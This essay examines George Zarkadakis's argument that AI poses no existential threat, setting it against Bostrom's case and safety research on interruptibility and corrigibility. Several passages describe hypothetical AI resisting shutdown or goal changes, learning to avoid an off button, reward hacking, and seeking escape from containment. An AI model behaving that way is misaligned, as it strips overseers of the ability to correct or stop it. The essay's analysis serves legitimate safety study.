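# George Zarkadakis on whether artificial intelligence will save or destroy humanity

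## The book and the fears it answered

George Zarkadakis (born 1964) is a Greek science writer, novelist and consultant with a doctorate in artificial intelligence (AI). His popular history of the subject, *In Our Own Image* (2015), was subtitled "Will artificial intelligence save or destroy us?" in Britain. A year later he addressed the second half of that question in a short polemic in HuffPost, *Elon Musk Is Wrong About AI. Here's Why*. The entrepreneur Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI might be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Zarkadakis thought they were mistaken. He accepted that a machine could in theory wipe people out by accident, but he considered this improbable in practice and preventable by good engineering.

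The book is a long cultural and scientific history with an epilogue on the future of humanity, while the article is under a thousand words long and almost entirely about the threat. A claim in the article is therefore no evidence that the same claim appears in the book.

### A science writer with a doctorate in AI

Zarkadakis wrote his doctorate on AI in medicine at City University, London, and later founded a popular science magazine in Southeast Europe, according to the Atlantic Council's *George Zarkadakis*. France knighted him for his science communication. BookBrowse's *George Zarkadakis*, a publisher's biography from March 2016, lists jobs at Accenture and Silicon Graphics and describes him as a digital transformation consultant and web entrepreneur. Around the same time, he led digital work in the communications and change management practice of Towers Watson, a consulting firm. The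 World Economic Forum's *George Zarkadakis* also credits him with novels and plays.

Zarkadakis has a stronger technical background than most newspaper critics of Musk, but his biographies describe someone who trained in AI and then mostly explained it to others rather than working in an AI laboratory. People who cited him did not always make this distinction. In a 2018 Fox Business article, *Stick to cars and rockets, Elon*, Robert Atkinson, president of a Washington think tank on technology policy, contrasted Musk with the computer scientists "who actually build and study AI". His first example was Zarkadakis, whom he called an AI scientist.

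### The two editions and their contents

Rider, a British imprint of Penguin Random House, published the book in March 2015. Pegasus published an American edition in March 2016 with a different subtitle, "Savior or Destroyer? The History and Future of Artificial Intelligence". The American subtitle describes the book better, because most of it is history.

*In Our Own Image* has sixteen chapters in three parts. The first part, "Dreaming of electric sheep", has six chapters on myth and fiction, including "The mechanical Turk" and "Prometheus unbound". Zarkadakis traces the human habit of attributing minds to things, from Paleolithic totems through golems and Frankenstein's creature to the films *Metropolis* and *Blade Runner*. According to Kirkus Reviews, his interest came partly from seeing *Forbidden Planet*, a science-fiction film with a famous robot, as a child. He writes that it "changed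 my life forever".

The next five chapters, "The mind problem", cover the old dispute over whether the mind is immaterial or produced by living tissue. Zarkadakis leans towards the second view. He also collects the metaphors people have used to explain human intelligence. The psychologist Robert Epstein later drew on this material in *The Empty Brain*, an essay reprinted by Eklavya that argues against the idea that brains are computers. Epstein credits the book with identifying six such metaphors from the past 2,000 years. The last part, "Ada in Wonderland", is named after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about Charles Babbage's planned computing engine. Its five chapters cover logical paradox, the first programs, wartime code-breaking at Bletchley Park, Google, and machines that think.

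Zarkadakis makes his closing argument in the epilogue, "The future of humanity", which comes between the sixteenth chapter and a timeline of AI's history. The epilogue's title is a safer reference than a page number, since the British edition has 384 pages and the American one, according to a 2017 review of *In Our Own Image* in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, has 362 after its preliminary pages. By the end of the book, Zarkadakis foresees a time when "post-humanism will have morphed into trans-humanism", as quoted in Publishers Weekly's notice of *In Our Own Image* (2016). Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits, so the book's conclusion concerns what people may become as well as whether they survive.

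Reviewers disagreed about the book. Kirkus gave it a starred review and praised its lucidity. The Publishers Weekly reviewer considered it the most comprehensive history of AI for the digital age, but said it neglects non-Western thought, especially Japan's. The New York Journal of Books review of *In Our Own Image* was much harsher. Its critic found no definitions of intelligence, machine consciousness or human consciousness in the text, and complained that Zarkadakis had substituted popular culture for popular science. If the critic is right, the missing definitions are a serious gap for anyone who wants to use the book in the argument about risk, because much of that argument depends on what "intelligence" means.

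### The warnings of Hawking and Musk

In August 2014 Musk suggested on Twitter that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* cited the remark when Musk returned to the subject that autumn. On 24 October, at a conference of the aeronautics and astronautics department of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), an audience member asked him about AI. He answered that people should be very careful with it, and that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat", it was "probably that". *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI*, published by CSER, a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks, quotes him at greater length. He said he was increasingly inclined to want "some regulatory oversight, maybe at the national and international level". He then made the remark that reached the headlines, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the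 demon." He was referring to stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, but turns out to be wrong.

The press made Musk's warning sound somewhat more certain than it was. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*, wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms", although Musk was guessing and had said "probably". Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) kept the hedge in the quotation but not in the headline. The demon image was also unhelpful because it suggests a malevolent creature, whereas Musk's story is about a man who overestimates his own control.

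Hawking's warning to the BBC appeared on 2 December 2014. He had been asked about his new speech system, developed by Intel, which included software from the British company Swiftkey that learned how he thought and suggested his next word. Hawking said that primitive AI had already proved very useful, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass people. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him as saying that full AI, once developed, "could spell the end of the human race". In his view, such a machine would "take off on its own" and redesign itself ever faster, while humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

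In the same report, the BBC quoted a dissenter, Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would remain in charge of the technology "for a decently long time", but he granted that nobody could know whether a machine more intelligent than humans would help humanity, ignore it or destroy it.

These are short remarks, two of them replies to questions on the spot, and neither man set out an argument in them. Hawking came closest. He described machines that redesign themselves and humans losing the competition with them, but he didn't explain why such machines would harm people. Neither man said on these occasions that the machine would need to be conscious.

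### Bostrom's argument

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, supplied the missing steps in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It became a best-seller, as The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) reports, and Musk was among those who recommended it. The title refers to a machine that far outperforms humans in nearly every intellectual task, whether or not it has experiences or a sense of self.

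*Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review in the journal *Futures*, briefly summarizes Bostrom's reasoning. Bostrom treats intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and infers that more or less any level of intelligence can go together with more or less any final goal. This is his orthogonality thesis. Brundage gives the example of an agent as intelligent as Einstein whose final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard for the rest of his life. We would not expect to meet such a person, but the description is not contradictory, and the designers of a machine can combine knowledge and goals in ways that human biology does not. If the thesis holds, we cannot assume that a machine will become benevolent merely because it becomes intelligent.

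Bostrom then observes that very different goals call for many of the same means, which he calls instrumental convergence. An agent whose goal is to count grass can't do so once it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running. It also has a reason to resist changes to its goals, because a later version with other goals would stop counting. More computing power, better technology and more material resources would also help, as they would with nearly any goal. To behave this way, the machine needs only a goal and enough understanding to see what serves it, not a fear of death or an appetite for power.

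Together, the two theses imply that choosing a superintelligence's final goal is dangerous. By default, it would do what its makers asked for, which may differ from what they wished they had asked for. Brundage borrows an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which a machine instructed to keep people "safe and happy" might entomb them all in concrete coffins on heroin drips. A weak machine with such a goal would be a nuisance, and its owners would correct it. A machine that could outplan its owners and had reasons to avoid correction might prevent them from doing so.

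How could one machine get so far ahead? Bostrom expresses the speed at which a system's intelligence grows as a fraction:

rate of growth = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving an AI system, and recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. At first the effort comes from human developers, but after what Bostrom calls the crossover point, most of it comes from the system itself. If this effort then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence while the difficulty stays constant, each gain speeds up the next and growth becomes exponential. Bostrom did not rule out a slow rise, but he took a fast or moderate one seriously enough to consider that a single project might outpace all others and impose its goals on the world.

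This was the most contested part of the argument, and Brundage, who admired the book, did not think Bostrom had settled it. The economist Robin Hanson objected that "intelligence" means being good at many mental tasks, using many separate modules. On that view, no single improvement could raise intelligence as a whole, and no one project could plausibly get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace looked for evidence that more effort, measured by funding, produces faster technological progress, and found surprisingly little. Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, suspected that exponentially growing complexity might one day block further progress in AI, and that human intelligence may face the same barrier. All three objections concern speed and concentration and do not address the two theses about goals. Brundage thought Bostrom's work on safe design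 useful even if no dominant superintelligence ever appears.

Bostrom wanted society to hold back dangerous technologies, speed up protective ones, and develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage found these proposals hard to disagree with but short on specifics. Goertzel (2015), an AI developer writing as a critic, thought Bostrom wanted heavy regulation and perhaps to restrict advanced work to a small group of government-approved researchers.

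Luke Muehlhauser, who shared Bostrom's concern, was already trying to correct misunderstandings of it. He directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on the risks of advanced AI. In December 2014 he wrote *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* for the World Economic Forum. One mistake was to think that the danger lay in a machine that "wakes up" and turns against people. Muehlhauser thought this unlikely, and an example of treating AI too much like a person. He worried instead that a machine might cause human extinction as a side effect of using all available resources for its task. The other mistake was to think that the case for concern depends on such machines arriving soon. He and Bostrom both expected them later than most AI scientists did, but wanted to start early because the safety work might take decades. He also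 reported a survey in which the most-cited living AI scientists gave "existential catastrophe" an average probability of 8 per cent, against 40 per cent for an outcome that was good on balance. Even these experts on average thought catastrophe unlikely, though 8 per cent is not a small risk for the end of humanity.

### The article of 2016

By then there was a small genre of rebuttals. Brundage complained in 2015 that many opinion pieces claimed to debunk Musk by pointing to the limits of existing AI, and so missed the reason for starting safety research early. Zarkadakis's article is another rebuttal, but it is better than the pieces Brundage had in mind because its main objection is one of principle that would apply to future computers as much as to present ones.

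HuffPost's surviving copy of the article has neither a byline nor a date, so the attribution to Zarkadakis rests on other evidence, which is consistent. The piece appeared on HuffPost's contributor platform, now closed, where writers posted without going through an editor. HuffPost has an author page for Zarkadakis that names the book and both its publishers, and his BookBrowse biography of March 2016 lists the Huffington Post among the places he wrote for. Yates's Business Insider video, *This scientist thinks Elon Musk is wrong about the threat*, names him as author of *In Our Own Image* and shows him explaining why he thinks Musk is wrong. The article also mentions AlphaGo, the Go-playing program that Google DeepMind unveiled in January 2016, which is consistent with publication that year.

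It is his clearest short statement on the subject. He links what he calls the Musk-Hawking view to the "AI Singularity", the supposed point at which machines improve themselves beyond human understanding or control. He replies that no computer will ever be conscious, and that a machine without consciousness which destroys humanity in pursuit of a goal, such as lowering carbon dioxide, is a problem for safety engineers. He attributes the popularity of the fear to a wider loss of confidence in technology, which science-fiction films have fed.

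The article does not name Bostrom. The book may mention him in the text or the endnotes, but no chapter title refers to him or to *Superintelligence*, and the reviewers for Kirkus, Publishers Weekly and the New York Journal of Books do not mention him. The New York Journal of Books review does report a discussion of whether we live in a computer simulation, an idea that Bostrom made famous, but other writers and several films had used it too. The dates also suggest that the book was not a reply to the alarm, since *Superintelligence* came out less than a year before the British edition and Hawking spoke to the BBC only three months before it. The article was a reply. Its carbon dioxide example, like Armstrong's concrete coffins, involves a machine that takes a badly chosen goal literally, so Zarkadakis was answering a version of Bostrom's argument there, whether or not he had read *Superintelligence*.

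## Why he thought a computer would never turn against its makers

Zarkadakis devoted the largest part of his HuffPost article to one kind of machine: a computer that becomes aware of itself, thinks about people and decides to get rid of them. He believed that no such computer could exist. Set out in steps, his argument is this:

1. The superintelligence that Musk and Hawking fear is a conscious machine. It would reflect on biological life, find it pointless, and exterminate us or use us for its entertainment.
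2. The brain is a computer only in metaphor. It does not literally store memories or process information.
3. Consciousness is not symbolic, so no amount of symbolic reasoning adds up to it.
4. Every computer is a symbolic machine, meaning one that works by manipulating logical symbols. This includes computers that run neural networks, such as AlphaGo.

Conclusion: no computer will ever have an "I" that could judge humanity pointless.

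The two claims about symbols would support this conclusion on their own. He needs the claim about the brain only to answer the argument that a computer can be conscious because the brain is a computer and is conscious. Rebutting that argument doesn't prove that a computer can't be conscious. Even if the brain is nothing like a computer, a computer might be conscious in its own way, much as aeroplanes fly without flapping their wings.

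### Is the brain a computer?

Zarkadakis led up to this claim in the book with six historical metaphors for intelligence. In the earliest, as History News Network's *The brain is not a computer* retells it, a god formed humans from clay and infused them with its spirit. The failure of earlier metaphors is weak evidence against the latest, the computer, because scientists can turn it into detailed models of memory or vision and test them against experiments, which nobody could do with clay and spirit.

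The neuroscientist Romain Brette offers a better reason for doubt. In *What is computational neuroscience?*, he argues that artificial neural networks are algorithmic but the brain, on the face of it, is not, because its neurons interact in continuous time with no evident division into steps. A row of falling dominoes behaves somewhat like an algorithm because it moves through separate steps. The brain seems more like a tent in the wind, which physics describes perfectly well even though its movement isn't algorithmic.

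Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argued the opposite in *Face It, Your Brain Is a Computer* (The New York Times, 2015). He pointed out that most early computers were analog, working with continuously varying quantities, and that nobody yet knows whether the brain is analog, digital or a mixture. If analog machines count as computers, the comparison with a tent is weaker, so part of this dispute is about how widely to use the word "computer". Zarkadakis's position has able defenders, but he presented it as a plain fact that Musk and Hawking had overlooked.

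### Symbols and experience

His claim about AlphaGo was better supported. A neural network has many simple units that each add up weighted numbers from other units and pass on a result. Its developers set the weights by training the network on examples or practice games rather than writing rules for good play. On an ordinary computer, though, all of this is arithmetic on binary digits. Alan Turing's imaginary device, which reads and writes marks on a tape according to a fixed table of rules, could do the same arithmetic given enough tape and time. This is what Zarkadakis meant when he called every computer a Turing machine.

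Zarkadakis's argument uses "symbolic" in two senses. AlphaGo's hardware processes symbols, but those symbols do not stand for stones or strategies, and its play is not a chain of logical reasoning about Go. Similarly, even if having an experience is nothing like reasoning with symbols, a system whose parts process symbols might still have experiences. To rule that out, Zarkadakis needs a further premise, that the whole can't be conscious if its parts only process symbols, and he never argues for it. According to Paul Fayter's review in *Perspectives on Science and Christian Faith*, the book follows the biologist Francis Crick, who held that consciousness is entirely due to the behaviour of cells and their atoms. That view makes the premise harder to defend, because no single cell is conscious. The argument assumes its conclusion unless Zarkadakis can explain why unconscious cells can make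 up a conscious brain but unconscious symbol-processing parts could not make up a conscious system.

Zarkadakis also wrote that "we have no idea" what consciousness is, but that "we are certain" it does not reduce to symbolic reasoning. These claims don't quite contradict each other, since it is possible to rule out one explanation without knowing the right one. But the article gives no reason for ruling out symbolic reasoning.

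Functionalists reject the missing premise because they define a mental state by the role it plays. Pain, for example, is the state that injury causes and that makes a creature pull away, complain and take more care next time. Any system organised in the right way can have such states, whatever it is made of. In a well-known thought experiment, surgeons replace a patient's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the old cells did. The patient keeps talking as before and insists throughout that she is awake. It is hard to say at which chip her experience would have stopped. If it never stops, silicon can support consciousness, and functionalists see no reason why a program with the same organisation could not be conscious too.

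Marcus granted that computers as we know them clearly lack emotions, but argued that emotions may still be the product of computation, since the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in them, seems to work by transmitting signals, much as the rest of the brain does. More recently, Benitez and colleagues (2024) drew on neuroscience and neuromorphic engineering, the design of circuits modelled on nerve cells, to answer critics who think that artificial agents cannot be conscious even in principle.

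*The unbearable lightness of information*, an essay Zarkadakis wrote for a humanist blog at about the time of the article, suggests how he would have responded. It considers the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to map the connections of the human brain and reproduce them on computers. Researchers had completed such a map only for a tiny worm, and had loaded its "worm mind" into a small robot that rolled about. Zarkadakis expected that doing the same with a human map would produce nothing, rather than a robot in search of meaning. He asked what the body is for if a person is only information, and thought that belief in a mind of pure information resembled the old belief in a soul. Information always has a physical body, he argued, and he invited readers to visit a computer farm and feel the heat.

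This is a fair criticism of people who write as though information could exist without matter. Functionalists don't have to claim that. They accept that every mind needs a physical system to realise it, and a building full of servers is a physical system.

He could have given a stronger answer. A computer can simulate a storm in every detail without anything getting wet, so perhaps it could simulate a brain just as fully without feeling anything. The neuroscientist Anil Seth develops a position of this kind in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Seth doubts that computation is enough for consciousness and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely on current trajectories, though more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. Zarkadakis held a similar view, but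 with certainty.

Others doubt that anyone knows enough to decide. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *AI and Consciousness*, a book he was drafting in 2026, tries to convince readers that "the experts do not know". Zarkadakis may be right that a symbolic machine can't be conscious, but the question was open in 2016 and still is.

### What the book allows

According to the New York Journal of Books review of his book, Zarkadakis believes that people could develop a machine consciousness, though not through computer programming. He suggests that studying the brain might show how, but he can't explain the method. Someone who read only the article would probably conclude instead that he thought conscious machines impossible.

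Kirkus reported nearly the reverse, that whatever billions of neurons can accomplish "will eventually emerge from the right software". The passages that Fayter cites by page mostly support the New York Journal of Books over Kirkus. In them, Zarkadakis writes that human intelligence "cannot be captured in formal rules" and denies that biological consciousness reduces to computational machines. He also holds that intelligence is purely material, and that if brains can be conscious, other material objects can be too. In chapter 16 he wonders whether a machine might become conscious by copying the structure, connections and feedback loops of neurons in the cortex, or whether swarms of tiny robots that organise and reproduce themselves might evolve into intelligent organisms. Kirkus was paraphrasing, and probably failed to distinguish what brains do from what programs do.

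In both the book and the article, Zarkadakis denies that symbol-processing alone produces consciousness. "Abstract symbolic reasoning cannot provide meaning on its own," he writes in the book's fifteenth chapter, a line the New York Journal of Books critic quoted with some irritation because it came so late. But the book leaves open a route to conscious machines that the article never mentions. His argument about symbols would not apply to a brain-like device that was not a computer in his sense. Such a device might have an "I", and his argument gives no reason to think it couldn't judge humanity pointless. The article's reassurance is therefore limited to computers, although he was answering a fear about machines in general.

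The same critic's complaint about missing definitions is a little harsh when applied to consciousness, since researchers still have no agreed definition of it and no reliable test for it, as Quartz's *The ghost in the AI machine* (2026) notes. The gap is harder to excuse for intelligence, because working definitions were available, including Bostrom's. In the article, Zarkadakis asks whether human intelligence is a set of behaviours or "something deeper" that has to do with consciousness. He attributes the second view to Musk and Hawking and never says which he holds. Yet one can exist without the other. Seth, in Noema's *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, describes intelligence as "mainly about doing" and warns that we expect consciousness to accompany it only because the two go together in us.

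### Why the danger does not depend on consciousness

Safety researchers reply that a computer could be dangerous even if Zarkadakis is right that none will ever be conscious. In Bostrom's argument, the machine needs only great capability and a badly chosen goal, not hatred or an opinion about whether human life has a point.

Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, made this reply at length to another sceptic, the science writer Michael Shermer, who had quoted the claim that an AI without feelings would be "unable to want to do anything at all". Torres gave the example of a bulldozer whose throttle someone has wedged forward with a shoe, and repeated the risk scholar Olle Häggström's question of whether a heat-seeking missile needs emotions to strike its target. In Torres's main example, builders putting up a suburb destroy ant colonies because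 they want the land for something else and have far more power to reshape it, though they have nothing against ants. A superintelligence whose goals differed from ours might treat us in the same way.

These examples prove less than Torres wanted. The builders show that hatred is unnecessary, but they are conscious, and the missile, which isn't, can't plan a campaign. The reply needs an example of a machine that plans well without being conscious, and Zarkadakis had one in his own article. AlphaGo compares possible moves, estimates which of them make a win more likely, and plays accordingly. By his account it has no "I", yet it has a goal in the only sense that matters to its opponent. It also wins real games, whereas a simulated storm leaves everything dry. Planning is like Go in this respect, since a plan works equally well whether or not the planner feels anything.

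In *Living Together*, the computer scientist Neil Lawrence went further, concluding that "it is not sentient intelligence we should fear but non-sentient intelligence", partly because such systems can influence people without their noticing.

The one good argument left for Zarkadakis is that Go is a closed game and that open-ended thinking may require a mind. The philosopher Luciano Floridi (2016) argued roughly this in *Humans have nothing to fear from intelligent machines*, published in the Financial Times in January 2016. He observed that Deep Blue, the chess computer, and Watson, the quiz-show champion, were both versions of the Turing machine. A Turing machine has no understanding or consciousness, he wrote, and "lacks the intelligence even of a mouse". If a lack of consciousness kept computers that unintelligent, it would also keep them harmless.

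Events have counted against this inference, and a result from November 2026 is a clear example. In 2009 the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials whose inputs are strings of 0s and 1s and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A bit's influence is the square of the change in the polynomial's value when that bit is flipped, averaged over all inputs. In 0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃, for instance, flipping the fourth bit always changes the value by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25, while no other bit's influence exceeds 0.02. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that if the polynomial's value varies appreciably, at least one bit must have an influence that is not too small relative to the polynomial's degree, however many bits there are.

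They cared about the conjecture because of quantum computers. If a quantum computer answers a yes-or-no question after looking at its input *T* times, its chance of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. If the conjecture is true, an ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then the next, and stop when the remaining bits hardly matter. It could then approximate the quantum computer's answer on most inputs without exponentially more looks. Specialists built research programmes around the conjecture, and one attempted proof in 2019 turned out to be wrong.

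A startup called Physical Superintelligence (PSI) gave the problem to a research system running a non-public model from the AI company Anthropic. The system had a complete proof on the third day of its run, according to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). The proof passed a check by Lean, a program that verifies every step. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admitted that he had not yet understood the proof, but trusted it because Lean had certified it and human experts had gone through it. He thought people would very likely have found a proof too, given some more years.

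Lean does not check whether the system was conscious, and the proof would be equally valid if the system had felt nothing. The system was a symbolic machine by Zarkadakis's definition, yet it solved a problem that experts had failed to solve for seventeen years. Proving a theorem is very different from taking over the world, and people built the system and chose the problem. But if a machine can do original mathematics of this quality without an "I", the lack of an "I" is a poor reason to expect that machines will stay weak.

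### Was he fair to Musk and Hawking?

Zarkadakis wrote that Musk and Hawking "seem to think" of superintelligence as a conscious machine. He didn't support this with a quotation from either man, and neither of their 2014 warnings depends on the machine being conscious. Musk's comparison of AI to a demon did make this misreading easier, and Floridi also thought Musk feared something "Terminator-like".

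As further evidence, Zarkadakis said Hawking believed people would one day download their consciousness into a computer. If he did, that shows he thought a computer could be conscious, but not that he thought it had to be conscious to be dangerous.

Zarkadakis did acknowledge that Musk and Hawking also had in mind a machine without consciousness that "goes haywire", which was the more serious version of their worry, and he answered it separately, as a matter of engineering. But he treated it as an addition to their view, when it was much closer to the centre.

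The distinction disappeared when others cited him. In a 2018 Fox Business column, Robert Atkinson responded to a television interview in which Musk had said that people might end up like gorillas, confined to small pockets of the planet and to zoos. Atkinson quoted Zarkadakis asking whether computers really think and whether intelligence is the same thing as consciousness. He also paraphrased him as saying that computers surpass us in specific subsets of intelligence, but that brute computing power cannot equal the whole range of the brain's abilities. Atkinson then quoted the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who saw no chance that an AI would become "sentient" and subdue mankind with a robot army. Atkinson said openly that he wanted governments to fund AI and feared that talk of doom would lead them to restrict it.

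Only the paraphrase about the brain's abilities addresses what Musk had said, and Atkinson gave no argument for it. The questions about thinking and the dismissal of sentient robots concern consciousness, while Musk's comparison was about ability. Gorillas lost most of their range to humans, who could outthink them, regardless of how humans felt about gorillas.

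## Why he treated accidental extinction as an engineering problem

Zarkadakis accepted that a machine with no opinion about humanity could still destroy it. In his HuffPost article he called this "extinction by accident" and gave the example of a machine that is told to lower the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and does so by destroying all industry and then all "carbon-producing humans". He considered this possible in theory but improbable in practice, and wrote that safety engineering can make it even less probable.

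The line that Zarkadakis's publisher quotes from Stephen Cave's Financial Times review of *In Our Own Image* only praises the book's mix of science fiction, philosophy, technology and "deep history". The serious objections to Zarkadakis's view come from safety researchers, and events since 2026 have also given serious reason to doubt it.

### What the machine was not told

Suppose the machine ranks its plans only by how much carbon dioxide each would leave in the air. One plan replaces coal power over thirty years. Another wrecks every power station and factory this month. The second leaves less carbon dioxide, so it ranks higher. Billions of people would die, but the ranking doesn't count their deaths. The owners didn't tell the machine to keep people alive and leave them the means to live, probably because any human assistant would have taken that for granted.

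The last step of the example is slightly wrong, because people's breath adds almost nothing to atmospheric carbon dioxide over time. The carbon in it came from the air recently, by way of plants. A competent machine would account for this. It would have a better reason to remove people, because survivors would rebuild the factories and try to switch it off, but it would not need ill will at any step.

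Such a machine does exactly what its owners specified and has no faulty part, although Zarkadakis's description of it as one that "goes haywire" suggests a breakdown.

The obvious remedy is to add the missing instruction. The machine would then rank plans by something like

score = −*C* − *w*₁*H*₁ − *w*₂*H*₂ − …

where each *H* is a kind of harm and each *w* says how much that harm matters. Someone has to write the list and choose the weights. Very high weights are no solution, since a machine that may cause no harm at all could not close a single coal mine. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a practical guide, explains why the list is so hard to finish. A complex environment contains too many things that a machine might damage for designers to write a penalty for each, so the machine has to understand the value even of things its goal does not mention. The guide also describes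 some progress. In a method called inverse reward design, the machine treats its stated goal as incomplete, and this avoids side effects to some degree.

### How improbable is it?

Zarkadakis called the accident improbable because the machine would need access to "planetary infrastructure, weapon systems, communications", and would have to act without hindrance. That is a sensible point about a program confined to one company's servers, but he did not estimate the probability of either condition, and the two are not independent, because a machine that controlled communications would be harder to hinder. His own example also makes access more likely than he allowed. A machine could not lower a whole planet's carbon dioxide without affecting the outside world, so its owners would have to give it some influence over power stations or industry for it to be of any use.

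*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a later essay in Noema, makes a similar argument. It examines what would have to happen before extinction by a rogue AI became a realistic threat, and argues that the unknowns multiply so quickly in longer-range forecasts that planning around them is impractical. This is a good objection to detailed plans for machines far in the future, but a weaker one to general precautions, such as a reliable way of stopping a system, which do not depend on a particular forecast.

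The philosopher Huw Price (2023) thinks that even well-qualified commentators on AI overlook a simple rule of safety: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths, without counting the loss of all future generations. The danger therefore can't be dismissed just because it is improbable. Zarkadakis did not quite dismiss it, though, because he wanted engineers to reduce it further.

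### The "recent paper"

As evidence that they can, he wrote that engineers "have been doing this for centuries" and that "a recent paper" aimed to do the same for AI. The link to that paper is missing from the surviving text of the article, so it is uncertain which paper he meant. Two papers from mid-2016 fit.

One is a survey of research problems by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were concerned with accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) recounts their running example, a household cleaning robot. The survey lists five problems:

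- Side effects: the robot does unwanted things on the way to its goal.
- Reward hacking: it finds a loophole in the way its designers score its work.
- Scalable supervision: people cannot afford to check its work often enough.
- Safe exploration: while trying out quicker ways to mop, it must not put the mop into an electrical outlet.
- Distributional shift: it has to work in conditions that differ from those of its training.

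The carbon dioxide machine is an extreme case of the first problem.

The other candidate comes from *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong, the Oxford researcher who came up with the concrete coffins. MIRI announced the paper on 1 June 2016 in *New paper*. Orseau and Armstrong wanted to make sure that a machine that learns from experience would not learn to avoid or disable the "big red button" a human operator presses to stop it from doing harm.

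In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains during the outdoor job, and someone shuts the robot down and takes it inside, so it gets no reward. This lowers the average reward for the outdoor job to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owners consider the outdoor job more important.

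Orseau and Armstrong's solution begins with the button itself. Pressing it forces the robot to act differently for a while, instead of counting as an event in the robot's surroundings. The robot also needs a way of learning that disregards these forced actions. One standard method, Q-learning, already has this property. After each action it moves its estimate of that action's value towards

*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

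Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new situation, and the last term is the estimated value of the best action available there. The factor *γ*, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An interruption changes the robot's next action but not which action would have been best, so the robot does not learn to avoid being stopped. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action the robot takes next, even if it is forced, so a robot using Sarsa does learn to avoid interruption. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a simple change to Sarsa corrects this.

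The survey by Amodei and colleagues is closer to Zarkadakis's description of engineers who identify what could go wrong and devise techniques against it. Orseau and Armstrong's paper, which contains proofs, better fits his confident next sentence, "AI systems can be made safe to use", but neither paper justifies that claim. The survey listed problems that still needed research. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that the operator had already given the machine a correct reward, which the owners of the carbon dioxide machine failed to do.

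Their proof for Q-learning has two other relevant conditions. The button must sometimes fail during early training, though less and less often, because a machine that people always stop at the same point never learns what comes after it. The machine must also be able to get from any situation to any other and try every action repeatedly. Extinction violates that condition, since nobody can go back and try again. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a result for worlds with irreversible mistakes, but only for an idealised agent that no real computer could run.

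### Where safety researchers part from him

Safety researchers agree with Zarkadakis that making AI safe is technical work and that progress is possible. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* describes a systematic review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023, which found a large and growing field. Zarkadakis could have accepted most of the article's advice, which is to prioritize risks that researchers can already measure while keeping improbable catastrophes in view.

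Some AI safety researchers disagree with Zarkadakis's claim that engineers can solve the problem of accidental extinction "like all other engineering problems". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* accepts that parts of ordinary software safety engineering apply to AI, but warns against relying on them alone. Methods designed specifically for AI also have gaps. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three problems from the original 2016 paper with real cases and looked for difficulties that existing frameworks do not adequately address.

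Engineers have often made machines safe by studying accidents. In 1954 two Comets, early jet airliners, broke up in flight. Investigators put the fuselage of another Comet in a tank of water, varied the pressure inside until it split, and concluded that metal fatigue had caused the crashes. Later aircraft were safer because of what they learned. This method requires someone to survive the accident and change the design afterwards, so it would not work for an accident that killed everyone.

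Zarkadakis could answer that engineers also prepare for disasters they have never seen. They put strong containment buildings around nuclear reactors without waiting for a meltdown. This is the best version of his analogy, but a capable machine with a badly chosen goal, unlike a reactor, might look for a way out if its containment kept it from that goal.

So the analogy depends on whether the machine will accept correction, a property researchers call corrigibility. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) treats the red button as only one part of corrigibility. A corrigible machine would also let its makers fix what they regard as mistakes in its design, including mistakes in its goal.

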